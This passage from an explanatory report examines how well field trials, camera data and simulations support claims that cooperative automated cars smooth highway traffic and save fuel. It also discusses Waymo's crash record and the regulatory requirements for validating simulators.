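| Monday | 5 in a side test, while over 80 used factory cruise control | cruise control responded late; the set speed defaulted to 59 mph when a car stood still; the planner returned only default values |
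| Tuesday | 8 in a side test; the main fleet stayed in because of bad weather | none |
| Wednesday | over 80 | software mistook some eastbound places for westbound ones; the server was offline for about ten minutes |
| Thursday | over 80 | the server answered slowly or not at all |
| Friday | 100 | none |

Errors like the 59 mph fault matter for safety, but the factory cruise control still kept its distance from the car ahead, and a person at the wheel could step in. The team also limited the set speed to at most 5 mph above the car's recent average. None of this would have come up in highway-env, where every command reaches the car immediately.

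### What the cameras could and could not show

The test stretch's 276 pole-mounted cameras, spread along 4.2 miles of highway, produced about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues sorted the traffic by its distance behind the nearest active automated car. Speeds varied less among vehicles close behind such a car than among those further back. On Friday, the combined spread of speeds and accelerations in slow traffic was 29 per cent smaller within 300 metres behind an automated car than at 300 to 600 metres. This fits the idea that the automated cars damped the waves.

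This evidence falls short of proof because nobody knows what the traffic would have done without the automated cars. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they rule out comparing days because traffic varies too much from day to day. The only day without automated cars in the main fleet was the Tuesday, when the weather was bad.

Their fuel comparison has another weakness. They found that cars close behind an automated car burned fuel at a lower rate, but those cars were also driving more slowly. For example, a car that burns 1.0 gram a second at 15 m/s uses 67 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 1.2 grams a second at 20 m/s uses 60. Fuel per second therefore cannot show whether the traffic saved fuel over the journey.

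Lee and colleagues mapped fuel per metre, which avoids that problem. On Wednesday they found a patch of very high consumption where every automated controller was inactive, and on Thursday they found no patch of similar size. But Wednesday's patch lay between kilometres 5 and 6.5, and the road climbs from kilometre 5 to 6, which raises fuel use on any day. They also describe one wave that shrank as two active cars drove through it, grew past four inactive ones and shrank again behind several active ones. They call this an anecdote, but it suggests that the active cars may have damped the wave.

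The controllers were active only 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday and 78 per cent on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attributed the rise to drivers growing more comfortable with the system and to more reliable communication. In the simulation, the controller was always on.

Even the fuel figures are partly simulated. The cameras recorded how each vehicle moved, and formulas then estimated how much fuel it burned. Lee and colleagues had tested those formulas against a detailed simulation program and found that the results matched to within 4 per cent on flat roads. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) checked the models against a real Toyota RAV4 driving on rollers.

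In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, expected the cars in the trial to cut fuel consumption significantly for everyone on the road, but not to end congestion. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a later Berkeley blog post, gives energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. That is more than the 9 per cent predicted for congested traffic, but the two figures cover different groups of cars, and without a comparison period the higher one remains an estimate.

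A better design would have switched the controllers on and off at random times, much as medical trials assign treatments at random. The cameras could also supply a longer baseline. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) used nine weeks of weekday rush hours from the same stretch of road to estimate how much smoothing could reduce emissions.

The trial provides almost no evidence about crashes. If all 100 cars had averaged 40 mph for two hours on each of the three main mornings, they would have covered 24,000 miles. At the national rate, the expected number of cars in police-reported crashes over that distance is below 0.1, so even a crash-free trial would not show whether the controller affects crash risk.

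### Lane changes on real roads

The ring and interstate trials automated only speed, and people did the steering. Cooperative speed control has been tried on real highways since at least 1997, when, according to Lee and colleagues, cars linked by radio drove in platoons at high speed on Interstate 15 in San Diego. Cooperative lane changes have been tested much less. The nearest example is the trial of manoeuvre messages for cutting in, which shows that the messages work. Measuring how often cooperative lane changes go wrong would take thousands of them in ordinary traffic, and no published trial appears to have done this.

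MARL has also been used on Interstate 24, where it sets speed limits instead of controlling cars (*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, 2025). Drivers can ignore a poorly chosen limit, but a bad decision by a car changing lanes can cause a crash within a second or two.

### Driverless cars that do not cooperate

The largest road record for driverless cars comes from Waymo, whose cars, unlike the simulated CAVs, don't negotiate with one another for gaps. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

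This is the company's own analysis, but it covers enough miles to be taken seriously. At the national rate, human drivers would have about 140 injury crashes in 270 million miles, so an 82 per cent reduction is far too big to be luck. The same distance is only just becoming informative about deaths, because a car needs to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

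On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets.

A straight benchmark road has no closures, cones or police. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided in those drives, so even with these features added, a test that scores only collisions would have rated the drives as perfect. To catch the mistake, researchers would also have to count entries into closed lanes and failures to obey police.

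Waymo's average safety record also reveals little about a particular road. Its cars can drive very well over most of their miles and still handle a rare freeway situation badly. A cooperative controller with a collision rate of zero on one simulated highway is supported by far less evidence than Waymo's cars are.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation as part of the evidence for an automated car, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track or a public road. The manufacturer must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and how closely its results agree with physical tests.

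The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, calls for a credibility assessment of the whole chain of simulation tools. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether the data and code are sound, whether the people who run the tools have the right training, and whether the tools suit their purpose.

Published highway-env studies usually include no comparison with a physical test. A team could fairly easily close part of this gap by driving one real car through the same braking and lane-change commands as the simulated one, then publishing both sets of positions and speeds. The comparison with model cars in Delaware, for example, found an error of one car length.

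The simulated drivers are harder to validate. The ring suggests that a standard car-following formula can be about 16 per cent too slow even in the simplest traffic, with one lane and no merging. Researchers could correct that by adjusting a setting or two. But they cannot tune a simulated driver's response to cooperating CAVs until someone has recorded how people respond to them in real traffic.
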